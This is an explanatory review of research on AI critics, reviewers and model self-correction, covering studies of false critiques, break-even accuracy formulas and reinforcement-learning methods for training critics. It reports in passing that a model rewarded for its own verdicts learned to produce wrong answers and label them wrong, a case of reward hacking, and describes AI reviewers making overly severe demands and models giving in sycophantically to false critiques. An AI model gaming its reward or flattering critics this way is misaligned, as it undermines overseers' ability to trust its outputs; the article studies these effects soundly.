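In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated, whether it mattered, and whether it had enough evidence.

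| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. An editor who cared only about avoiding incorrect criticisms would choose the best human reviewer, while an author who wanted useful suggestions might prefer GPT-5.2.

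The experts were an imperfect reference because they often disagreed about which criticisms were incorrect. Two scientists independently judged each of 908 of the criticisms, and they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time. Because they considered most criticisms correct, they would have agreed on about 80% by chance. The published agreement figures imply that when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other did so only about a third of the time. If specialists with hours to work disagree this much, an ordinary rater is unlikely to catch most false criticisms.

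The scientists' comments help explain why. In 37 comments, they complained that the AI had said something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of future air quality for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, although the paper described a correction and gave its equation. The bias is real, so the criticism sounds expert, and a rater would have to search the methods section to find out it is false.

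More often, the AI was too severe. It demanded things that researchers in the field don't normally provide (54 comments) or made harsh or out-of-scope requests (46). For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. This was true, but the expert called it irrelevant because particle physics collaborations keep that material internally. Such criticisms are closer to nitpicks than to invented faults, but they could lower a rater's score just as much.

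Kim and colleagues also found some evidence that a critic can be more thorough without becoming less accurate. They built an automated version of the assessment, with an AI as the judge, and ran GPT-5.4 with a limit of five criticisms per paper and then a limit of 15. With the higher limit, the model made an average of 7.4 criticisms per paper, up from 3.6, and made 42% of the human reviewers' best criticisms, up from 27%. About 95% of its criticisms were correct, significant and well supported under both limits. CriticGPT could not lengthen its critiques without adding more false claims, but a stronger critic may be able to, at least up to a point.

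### When a critic adds more errors than it removes

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of a model's outputs are sound, the critic falsely flags 20% of those, and raters believe 30% of the false critiques. Of 1,000 outputs, 800 are sound, and the critic flags 160 of them. Raters believe 48 of these false critiques and wrongly mark down those outputs, which are 4.8% of the total.

The other 200 outputs are flawed. If the critic raises the share of flaws that raters catch from 27% to 45%, as in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, raters catch 36 more flaws, but the critic also causes 48 new errors. The two numbers would be equal if raters believed 22.5% of its false critiques, or if its false-alarm rate were 15%.

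| Sound outputs | False-alarm rate | Wrongly marked down per 1,000 | Flaws newly caught per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 48 | 36 |
| 80% | 10% | 24 | 36 |
| 95% | 20% | 57 | 9 |

The 30% is in line with what Jain and colleagues found for wrong verdicts, but the sentences they used were unusually hard. The 18-point gain comes from flaws people had deliberately hidden, and a modern critic might help much more. The second row also assumes the critic can halve its false alarms without missing more flaws. The bottom row is more worrying because the critic is the same as in the top row and only the work has improved.

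Luck may also explain some of the 36 newly caught flaws, because a rater can mark down a flawed output for an invented bug and never notice the real one. Recchia and colleagues pointed out in *FindTheFlaws* that studies of oversight seldom check whether people who reject flawed work have found its actual flaw.

The wrong labels reach the reward model as ordinary training examples. If the 48 errors are scattered at random, they mostly add noise, which more data can average out. But critics tend to repeat their mistakes. If all 48 errors fell on the 100 correct outputs that used one unusual programming technique, raters would have marked down nearly half of those outputs, and the reward model could learn to penalize the technique.

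## A mathematics experiment in which reviewers rejected correct answers

When a critique goes straight to the worker model, with no person in between, a false critique does harm only if the worker model abandons a correct answer. Mathematics problems with numerical answers make this easy to measure, because a program can grade each answer before and after revision.

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) ran such a test on 100 olympiad problems and recorded what happened after every rejection.

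### One worker model and three reviewers

The worker model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted each of the 100 problems once and got 52 right. Three reviewers judged every solution: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself (self-review), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Each reviewer saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a written critique. After a rejection, the worker model received its solution and the critique, and revised the solution once.

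| Reviewer | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 52 |
| Self-review | 85% (41 of 48) | 35% (18 of 52) | 69% | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% (27 of 48) | 2% (1 of 52) | 96% | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% (2 of 48) | 0% (0 of 52) | 100% (2 of 2) | 52 |

Self-review caught the most errors, but its gain of six points could be due to chance. The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b is very unlikely to be, since 12 answers went from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. The gap between the two final scores, 58 with self-review and 64 with gpt-oss-20b, could also be due to chance. The evidence is strongest for the difference in false alarms. Self-review rejected 17 correct answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b rejected none that self-review accepted. Llama accepted nearly everything, often restating the solution in more polished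 language, and doubled the cost without changing any final answers.

Two features of the set-up affect these rates. Because of a provider's limit on text length, Tanveer showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. Steps lost in the cut may have looked like gaps in the argument, although the limit applied to all three reviewers. Also, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reports were unreadable and counted as acceptances. Tanveer points out that this can only lower the model's measured recall. It can also make the false-alarm rate look lower than it was, but even if all 16 unreadable reports had been false rejections, gpt-oss-20b would have rejected 17 correct answers, one fewer than self-review.

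The experiment can't show why gpt-oss-20b was the better reviewer, because that model comes from a different model family than the worker model and may also be better at mathematics. The experiment used one reviewer of each kind, one worker model and one round of revision, and Tanveer describes it as a controlled pilot.

### Four outcomes of a rejection

After a reviewer rejects an answer, the worker model can repair it (wrong to right), damage it (right to wrong), give a different wrong answer, or return the same answer. Tanveer calls the critique ignored in the last case.

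| Outcome | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 9 | 12 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 23 | 12 |
| Ignored, and the answer was wrong | 9 | 3 |
| Ignored, and the answer was right | 15 | 1 |
| All rejections | 59 | 28 |

The worker model also kept its answers after both of Llama's rejections. Only repairs and damage change the score. In self-review, repairs added 9 and damage subtracted 3, which moved the score from 52 to 58.

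One of the three damaged answers came from a geometry problem. The worker model correctly answered 17, after counting 17 sets of three points that do not lie on a line, each of which determines a circle. The self-reviewer objected that several sets might determine the same circle, which should be counted only once. It cited the nine-point circle, which passes through nine notable points of any triangle, and argued that the true count must be smaller. The theorem is real and the concern was sensible, but the conclusion was wrong. The worker model accepted the critique and changed its answer to 7.

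In another critique, the self-reviewer gave a formula, without justification, for the number of bishops that fit on a chessboard under certain rules. The formula produces 42, but the correct answer is 38. Tanveer chose these examples for clarity, so they don't show how common each kind of mistake was.

### The false critiques that the worker model ignored

Self-review rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers but spoiled only 3, because the worker model left the other 15 unchanged. The damage therefore understates how often self-review was wrong. Each problem has one correct number, so any change to a correct answer makes it wrong. If the worker model had changed all 18 and made the same nine repairs, the score would have been 52 + 9 − 18 = 43, well below the score with no review.

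Tanveer attributes the low damage to "revision inertia", but the worker model kept its answer after 83% of the false rejections and only 22% of the true ones (9 of 41). It may have detected which critiques were wrong by reading them. Or it may have solved each problem again, reaching the same answer where it could solve the problem and a new wrong answer where it couldn't. The 23 changes from one wrong answer to another fit the second explanation. Either way, the worker model had a source of information besides the critique, as the air traffic controllers did with their radar displays.

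This protection comes from the worker model, so a reviewer that seems harmless with one worker model could do serious damage with a more compliant one. A developer who measures only damage would not anticipate the difference.

Pushing a model to change its answers can backfire. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested five instructions that asked 11 models to reconsider their answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request did the least harm, and more forceful instructions to switch answers increased changes from right to wrong more than changes from wrong to right.

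Ignoring critiques also does harm, because some of them are right. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organizing copies of one model on 4,181 competition problems. One gave the copies fixed roles as planner, solver and reviewer. The other had three equal copies discuss a shared answer that all of them had to approve. The dedicated reviewer's critiques had a precision of 86%, against 64% for critiques in the group discussion. Yet correct critiques changed the next answer only 34% of the time in the fixed-role system, compared with 94% in the discussion, and the fixed-role system solved fewer problems (85.2% against 89.2%).

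The two designs differ in many ways, so uptake may not explain the whole gap. The study's uptake figures also cover only correct critiques. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique lowered accuracy, while placing the critique directly in the solver's working text helped somewhat. A system needs high uptake of true critiques and low uptake of false ones, and a single uptake figure can't show whether it has both.

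### The accuracy at which review stops helping

Whether a round of review and revision raises the score depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right at the start, *r* the share of wrong answers that end up right, and *d* the share of right answers that end up wrong. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*.

The first term counts repairs and the second counts damage. The change is positive only when (1 − *p*)*r* > *pd*, which rearranges to

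*p* < *r* / (*r* + *d*).

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. Review improves the answers on average when accuracy is below this level and makes them worse when it is above. Reitich (2026) stresses in *Correction and Corruption* that the first equation is an exact accounting identity, with no assumptions about how the models work.

In Tanveer's experiment, self-review repaired 9 of 48 wrong answers (19%) and damaged 3 of 52 right ones (6%), giving a break-even accuracy of about 76%. The worker model started at 52%, below break-even, so review raised its accuracy. If it had abandoned its right answer after each of the 18 false rejections, the damage rate and the break-even accuracy would both have been 35%. With gpt-oss-20b, no right answers were damaged, which puts break-even at 100%. But zero cases in 52 is statistically compatible with a true damage rate of nearly 6%, which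 would lower break-even to about 81%.

The starting accuracy can matter more than how careful the reviewer is. Zhang measured *r* and *d* for many open models that revised their own answers without outside help:

| Model and task | Starting accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school arithmetic | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
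| Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, yes-or-no questions | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one also changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had so few right answers to begin with that its accuracy rose 25 points. The larger one spoiled a far smaller share of its right answers but still lost accuracy. Olmo corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers than either Llama model, but its accuracy rose because it rarely changed a right answer.

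Across 29 models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning.

### A benchmark close to its break-even point

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports more favorable results. On its benchmark, CorrectBench, most self-correction methods raised average accuracy, especially on hard questions. With chain-of-verification, a method in which the model checks a draft against its own knowledge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right ones wrong. Tie and colleagues take this as evidence that self-correction works with little misjudgment.

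The break-even accuracy for those rates is 40.8 / (40.8 + 7.5), or 84%. That is high, but good models often score higher. The table below shows how much this matters for each task. Its last two columns are calculated from the published rates and Claude's starting accuracy.

| Task | Starting accuracy | Repaired | Damaged | Break-even accuracy | Expected change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
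| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | 80% | +18.8 |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | 82% | +0.2 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | 89% | +0.2 |

On two of the three tasks, Claude was almost exactly at the break-even point, so nearly all the expected benefit comes from GPQA. These estimates are rough because the answers Claude revised came from several models. A second method, RARR, which looks up evidence with a search tool, repaired 47.1% of wrong answers and damaged 4.5% of correct ones, so its break-even accuracy is 91%.

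The GPQA gains may also be partly an artifact of grading. GPQA is normally a four-option multiple-choice test, so random guessing would score 25%. Some models in the benchmark started below 10%, possibly because the grader could not read many of their first answers.

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) found that this problem can badly distort measurements of self-correction. A grading program usually counts an unreadable answer as wrong. If the model reaches the right answer but states it clearly only on the second try, the program records a repair. If the revision runs out of space before the final answer, the program records damage. In 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common, these effects were larger than the effect of real changes in the answers. Changing the prompts could turn an apparent loss from self-correction into an apparent gain.

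### Why better worker models need more precise critics

Review lowers the score unless the ratio of *r* to *d* is at least *p*/(1 − *p*). Reitich notes that this minimum is 3 for a worker model that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a critic that damages more than about 5% of right answers lowers the score even if it repairs every wrong one.

Reitich applies this reasoning to a test of GPT-4 by Huang and colleagues (2024). GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 arithmetic problems correctly, but after it reviewed its own answers, only 183 were correct. Since only 9 answers were wrong before the review, GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 correct answers to wrong ones. When the researchers told it which answers were wrong and had it revise only those, the number correct rose from 191 to 195. GPT-4 could repair some of its mistakes, but it had made too few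 for the repairs to offset its false alarms.

The same condition can be put in terms of the critic's flags. If a share *s* of true flags lead to a repair and a share *h* of false flags lead to damage, review helps only when

precision > *h* / (*s* + *h*).

For self-review in Tanveer's experiment, *s* was 22% and *h* was 17%, so precision had to exceed 43%, and it was 69%. If the worker model had obeyed every false critique, *h* would have been 100% and the required precision 82%, which self-review did not reach.

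This threshold stays the same as the worker model improves, but precision falls, as in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs. If the worker model had been right on 90% of problems and nothing else had changed, the self-reviewer's precision would have dropped to about 22%, and review would have lowered accuracy by about three points. The precision of gpt-oss-20b would still have been about 76%. To maintain its precision as the worker model improves, a critic has to raise fewer false alarms.

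*r* and *d* probably change as worker models improve, and the remaining errors may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three older models on 500 arithmetic problems each. The most accurate, a DeepSeek model that got 94% right, corrected five of its 30 errors (16.7%) when asked to check its work, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude 3 Haiku. With so few errors, DeepSeek's true rate could be as high as the others'. Li did not measure damage, which may also fall, since a model that solves a problem easily is more likely to get the same answer again.

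### Repeated rounds

If *r* and *d* stay the same over several rounds of critique and revision, accuracy after each round follows from accuracy before it:

new accuracy = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*r*.

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage cancel out, which happens at the break-even accuracy, *r*/(*r* + *d*). A worker model's accuracy rises towards this value if it starts below it and falls towards it if it starts above. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − *r* − *d*.

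*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of rates in a simulation that motivated CTRL, its method for training critics. The next section covers CTRL's results. With strong critiques, a right answer had a 0.9 chance of staying right and a wrong one had a 0.3 chance of becoming right, so *d* is 0.1, *r* is 0.3 and the limit is 75%. With weak critiques, the chances were 0.7 and 0.15, so the limit is 33%. The simulation started at 10% accuracy. The rows that start at 90% apply the same rates to a better worker model.

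| Critiques | Start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 36.0% | 61.0% | 69.9% | 75% |
| Strong | 90% | 84.0% | 78.2% | 76.2% | 75% |
| Weak | 10% | 20.5% | 29.5% | 32.2% | 33% |
| Weak | 90% | 64.5% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 33% |

Critiques that improve the results of a poor worker model can worsen those of a good one, and more rounds worsen them further. The table assumes the system always keeps the latest version. Xie and colleagues also simulated choosing the most promising version from all the rounds, which can do better than these limits.

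Real models follow the formula fairly well. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models and eight sets of questions. They used the rates measured in a single round to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the results. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same.

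The assumption of constant rates is likely to fail when the easy errors run out. At the rates Li measured for a single attempt, three rounds should correct 61% of GPT-3.5's errors, 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's and 42% of DeepSeek's. Li's procedure with up to three rounds corrected 68%, 61% and 20%, and DeepSeek gained nothing after the first round. The comparison is rough because the single-round and multi-round prompts differed, but it suggests that a strong worker model's real limit may be lower than one round implies.

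### Changed answers that are still wrong

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) gives a more pessimistic account of revision. It studied models that reviewed their own work and groups of three models that debated, using four sets of mathematics and science questions. In 14 combinations of model, task and method, between 53% and 94% of changed answers ended up wrong. The paper counts any change in the answer as "detection", whether or not a model reported a fault.

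Tanveer's results look similar on this measure. Of the answers that changed after a rejection, 74% ended up wrong with self-review and 50% with gpt-oss-20b. Yet the score with gpt-oss-20b rose by 12 points, because all of the failed revisions had started from wrong answers. Those revisions wasted computation but did not lower accuracy.

Nilayam and colleagues go too far when they argue that extra rounds or extra models can't raise expected accuracy while most changes end in a wrong answer. In their own data, 84% of the changes GPT-4.1 made while debating competition mathematics ended in a wrong answer, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Majority voting among the three copies of the model may explain part of that gain.

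Nilayam and colleagues also report that fewer than 2% of changes affected answers that had been right, which would make damage almost negligible. Their accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with this. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed about 22% of them, and about a third of the changes produced a right answer. Those changes should have added roughly seven points, but accuracy fell by two, from 66.5% to 64.5%, so about 9% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong. Unreadable revisions could account for some of these losses. Taken at face value, the figures imply that GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of its wrong answers and made 14% of its right ones wrong. At those rates, gains and losses would cancel out at a starting accuracy of about 61%, slightly below GPT-4.1's 66.5%.

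### Models that correct themselves successfully

Self-review can produce fewer false alarms than it did in Tanveer's experiment. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B more than 7,000 trivia questions, then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. It rejected only 2% of its right answers (its false-alarm rate), but also only 32% of its wrong ones (its recall). When it answered again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, a gain that was small but too consistent to be chance.

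The self-reviewer in Tanveer's experiment caught 85% of errors but improved its answers little, while Gemma clearly improved despite missing most of its errors. The tasks were very different, since recalling a fact involves no chain of reasoning in which a critic can find a nonexistent flaw, but it evidently helped that Gemma rarely rejected its own answers. When it recognized an error, it nearly always changed the answer, and about a third of the new answers were right.

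Another approach is to decide case by case whether to revise. Zhang trained classifiers to make this choice from signs in the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On the yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when a classifier chose which ones to revise. On causal reasoning, the classifier for a larger Qwen model chose so few answers to revise that accuracy stayed at 56.1%, while revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because it's unclear from the surviving records whether every classifier was tested on fresh questions.

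## Reinforcement learning for critics and the correct answers they break

Developers can limit the harm from a bad critic by choosing which answers to revise, but they can also train the critic to break fewer correct answers. They usually can't check whether a written critique is true, but on programming and mathematics problems they can check the answer the worker model gives after reading the critique, and reward the critic when that answer is right.

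### How CTRL trains a critic

Xie and colleagues did this in CTRL, the method whose simulation appeared in the previous section. The critic and the worker model both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and training changed only the critic. Each training step works as follows:

1. The worker model writes a program for a competition problem.
2. The critic writes several different critiques of that program, each with an analysis, suggestions and a verdict.
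3. The worker model revises the program once for each critique.
4. A computer runs each revised program on the problem's tests. The critique earns 1 if the program passes them all and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Training makes a critique more likely if it earned more than the group's average and less likely if it earned less.

The size of each adjustment depends on the critique's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the critic writes eight critiques of a correct program, and one leads the worker model to break it. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the harmful critique scores −2.6 and the other seven score +0.4 each. But the reward does not discourage a false critique that the worker model does not act on, because the program still passes and the critique receives the same reward as accurate praise.

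Before this stage, Xie and colleagues trained the critic to reproduce, without hints, critiques that the model had written with hints based on real test results. If a program passed, the hint called for brief praise. If it failed in part, the hint included the error message and the failing test.

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems. It gives repaired and broken programs as percentages of all problems, and the last column is calculated from the others.

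| Critic | Solved after revision | Repaired | Broken | Share of correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 23% |
| Trained only on examples | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 38% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11% |
| Untrained, but shown test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% | 0% |

After training on examples, the critic helped fix more of the incorrect programs, but its critiques also broke more than a third of the correct ones, so the final score was no better than with the untrained critic. The examples came from a model that had hints about which programs failed. The trained critic may have learned to describe faults as confidently as that model did, even when it was only guessing.

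Reinforcement learning then cut the number of correct programs the critic broke by nearly three quarters. Over five runs, the example-trained critic broke 25 of 65 correct programs, and the final critic broke 7. The sample is small because the worker model solved only about 13 of the 165 problems in each run.

The last row of the table is good evidence that the damage came from critics not knowing which programs were correct. With the same worker model and problems, a critic that could see the test results broke no programs. The feedback still has to be clear, because the worker model broke 1.33% of programs when it received the raw test results without a critique, even though those results showed which programs had passed.

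The trained critic avoided damage even though its comments led the worker model to rewrite more of its code than the untrained critic's comments did. The critic became only slightly better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, with its combined score for recognizing both kinds rising from 68.6 to 69.1 during reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement must have come from what the critiques led the worker model to do, which is what the reward measured.

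Avoiding damage to correct answers matters more on easier problems, as the break-even formula implies. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, the worker model solved 77.8% on its first attempt. With GPT-4o as the critic, it repaired 3.8% and broke 4.2%, and after five rounds its score had fallen to 74.6%. With the CTRL critic, it repaired less, 2.4%, but broke only 1.4%, so its score rose to 78.8%.

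The CTRL critic also raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%, although it had not trained with GPT-4o, but it broke about 12% of GPT-4o's correct programs. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o scored higher with the untrained critic (35.4%) than with the trained one (33.4%).

### Three rewards that produced poor critics

CTRL rewards the critic only for the revised answer. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested this reward and two alternatives on school arithmetic problems, using a 3-billion-parameter model. Let *c*₀ be 1 if the worker model's first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *c*₁ be the same for its revised answer. The three rewards are:

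- refinement reward = *c*₁
- change reward = *c*₁ − *c*₀
- correction reward = 1 for a repair, 0.2 if both answers are right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

| What happens to the answer | Refinement reward | Change reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right to right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong to wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The refinement and change rewards made the critic too cautious. It mostly encouraged the worker model to keep its answers, so the worker changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but did not get much better at correcting wrong answers. The correction reward made the critic too aggressive. The worker corrected more wrong answers but still changed right answers to wrong ones.

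With each of the three rewards, the critic got better at recognizing either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognizing the other kind. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the rewards all depending on the worker model's answers and never directly on the critic's verdict.

A short calculation suggests why the critics erred in different directions. Suppose the critic thinks an answer has a probability *q* of being right. If it objects, the worker model repairs a wrong answer with probability *s* and spoils a right one with probability *h*. Under the refinement reward, objecting pays when

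(1 − *q*)*s* > *qh*,

which is the break-even condition from the previous section applied to one answer. The change reward creates the same incentive, because it only subtracts *c*₀, which the critic can't affect. Under the correction reward, spoiling a right answer costs only 0.2, so objecting pays when

(1 − *q*)*s* > 0.2*qh*.

If *s* and *h* are equal, the critic should object when *q* is below 50% under the refinement reward and below 83% under the correction reward. The worker model got about 66% of these arithmetic problems right. A critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would therefore do best by approving everything under the refinement reward and rejecting everything under the correction reward. The real critics leaned in those directions but were less extreme.

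### Rewarding correct verdicts first

The full Critique-RL method trains the critic in two stages. In stage one, the critic receives a reward of 1 when its verdict on the first answer is correct and 0 when it isn't, whatever the worker model does next. In stage two, it receives the refinement reward plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the stage-one critic. A critic that falsely rejects an answer misses the 0.2 even if the worker model ignores the rejection, a case that CTRL's reward doesn't penalize.

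Xi and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of mathematics problems. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter worker model was right after revision:

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| Trained only on examples | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% |

On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the critic trained on examples made the worker model's answers worse. Its verdicts were right 68.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a critic that approved every answer. On MATH, its verdicts were slightly less accurate, but it improved the worker model's answers because fewer of them were right to begin with, so the critic had fewer to turn wrong.

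Critique-RL turned the loss on AQuA into a small gain. On the test's 254 questions, the worker model lost ten right answers with the example-trained critic, but gained four with CTRL and six with Critique-RL. The larger gains on MATH and GSM8K are better evidence that rewarding verdicts helps.

The worker model in these experiments was unusually compliant. Before training any critic, Xi and colleagues had trained it on 12,000 examples to follow critiques faithfully when revising its answers. The worker model in Tanveer's experiment ignored most false rejections. The same example-trained critic might have done less harm to a worker model like Tanveer's, but its true critiques might also have helped less.

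*ProCrit* (2026) describes a similar combination for a critic that helps detect sarcasm in posts with images. The critic gets a reward of 1 when its critique leads to a wrong answer being corrected, −1 when it leads to a right answer becoming wrong, and 0 when correctness doesn't change. A separate reward encourages the critic to score right answers high and wrong ones low.

Rewarding a critic for its verdicts can fail if the critic also influences the answers it judges. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, trained one model as both worker and critic. When they rewarded only its verdicts on its own fresh answers, the model seemed to learn to produce incorrect answers, which is easy, and label them all as incorrect. Using answers prepared in advance prevented this, as did also rewarding the model for correct answers.

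The size of the rewards also affects how readily a critic rejects work. If correct approvals and correct rejections earn the same reward, a critic maximizes its reward by rejecting any answer that is more likely wrong than right. In one test, Yang and colleagues gave a reward of 0.8 for a correct rejection and 0.6 for a correct approval, which makes rejecting the better choice once the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 43%. The critic became stricter and approved fewer of the right answers. A developer can therefore raise the false-alarm rate by accident by rewarding correct rejections more than correct approvals.

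### Spoiled revisions and learned habits

A false critique can lead the worker model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Training on such critiques might also make the model more likely to change correct work in general. Its later answers would then be at risk even if a later critique were only a mild question.

CTRL and Critique-RL provide evidence only of spoiled revisions. Both methods freeze the worker model while training the critic, so the worker's weights stay the same no matter how many correct answers it abandons.

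More recent work confirms that false critiques can turn right answers into wrong ones. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested how a model responded to advice on borderline questions, where advice was likely to matter. When the model could not see its earlier answer, 27.6% of its right answers became wrong after a note that only named a wrong answer, and 40.2% did after a note with a false argument. Without advice, 5.2% became wrong.

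When the model could see its earlier answer and reasoning, the bare note changed only 1.9% of right answers to wrong ones, but the false argument still changed 20.5%. So a detailed false critique can be much more dangerous than an unexplained objection. Showing the model its earlier work has a drawback as a defense, because it also made the model slower to accept correct notes.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, took critiques that had already turned a right answer wrong and gave them to a frozen worker model alongside its other attempts at the same graduate-level science questions. With four attempts per question, the model got at least one right on 68.2% of questions, compared with 74.8% when it worked alone. On a test of following instructions, however, it did better even with the harmful critiques than with none. The experiment is also somewhat artificial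 because it reuses each critique on a different answer.

Whether a worker model learns to give in to false critiques probably depends on how it is trained. If training rewards correct final answers, a model that gives in to false critiques gets less reward, so training should teach it to resist them. If the model learns to imitate revised answers that nobody has checked, it also learns the harmful changes. If the reward is the critic's approval, the model is rewarded for obeying the critic even when the critic is wrong.

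### SCoRe and training on repairs alone

An early and informative experiment on self-correction habits used no written critiques. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to answer a mathematics problem twice. Before the second attempt, the model always saw the same message, which said that there might be an error in its solution, so it had to decide for itself whether there was one.

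| Training | Right at first | Repaired | Broken | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| Imitating successful repairs only | 55.4% | 5.4% | 19.6% | 41.2% |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 53.6% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 54.0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% |

The untrained model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones when it saw the message. After training on examples in which the second answer always corrected the first, it changed 35%. That increase could be due to chance in a test of 500 problems. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right had a much clearer effect, reducing the share to 4%.

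The model kept making harmful changes even though its training examples contained none. The examples included many cases where changing an answer was right but none where leaving it alone was right. Training a worker model only on successful revisions may therefore leave it prone to changing correct work, even after every false critique is removed from the data.

Models can also learn the opposite habit of leaving their answers unchanged. With a different set of repair examples, adding examples in which a correct answer stayed correct made the model stop changing answers altogether. Ordinary reinforcement learning similarly taught the model to improve its first answer and then hardly change it, because this earned as much reward on the training problems as real self-correction.

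Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, avoids this in two steps. It first trains the second answer while keeping the first close to the original model's, so that the two answers don't become nearly identical. It then trains both, with a bonus proportional to *c*₁ − *c*₀. This is the change reward from Critique-RL, given to the worker model instead of the critic. It gives the model extra reward for correcting a wrong answer and a heavy penalty for breaking a correct one.

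### ReCrit and the worker that learns to resist

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also updates the worker model, which answers a scientific question, receives feedback and answers again. The feedback comes from fixed templates that challenge the answer, ask for a check or express support. The program picks a template at random, regardless of whether the answer is right, so it challenges some right answers.

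Training assigns a value to each of four outcomes:

| Outcome | ReCrit's name | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right to right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Right to wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |
| Wrong to wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |

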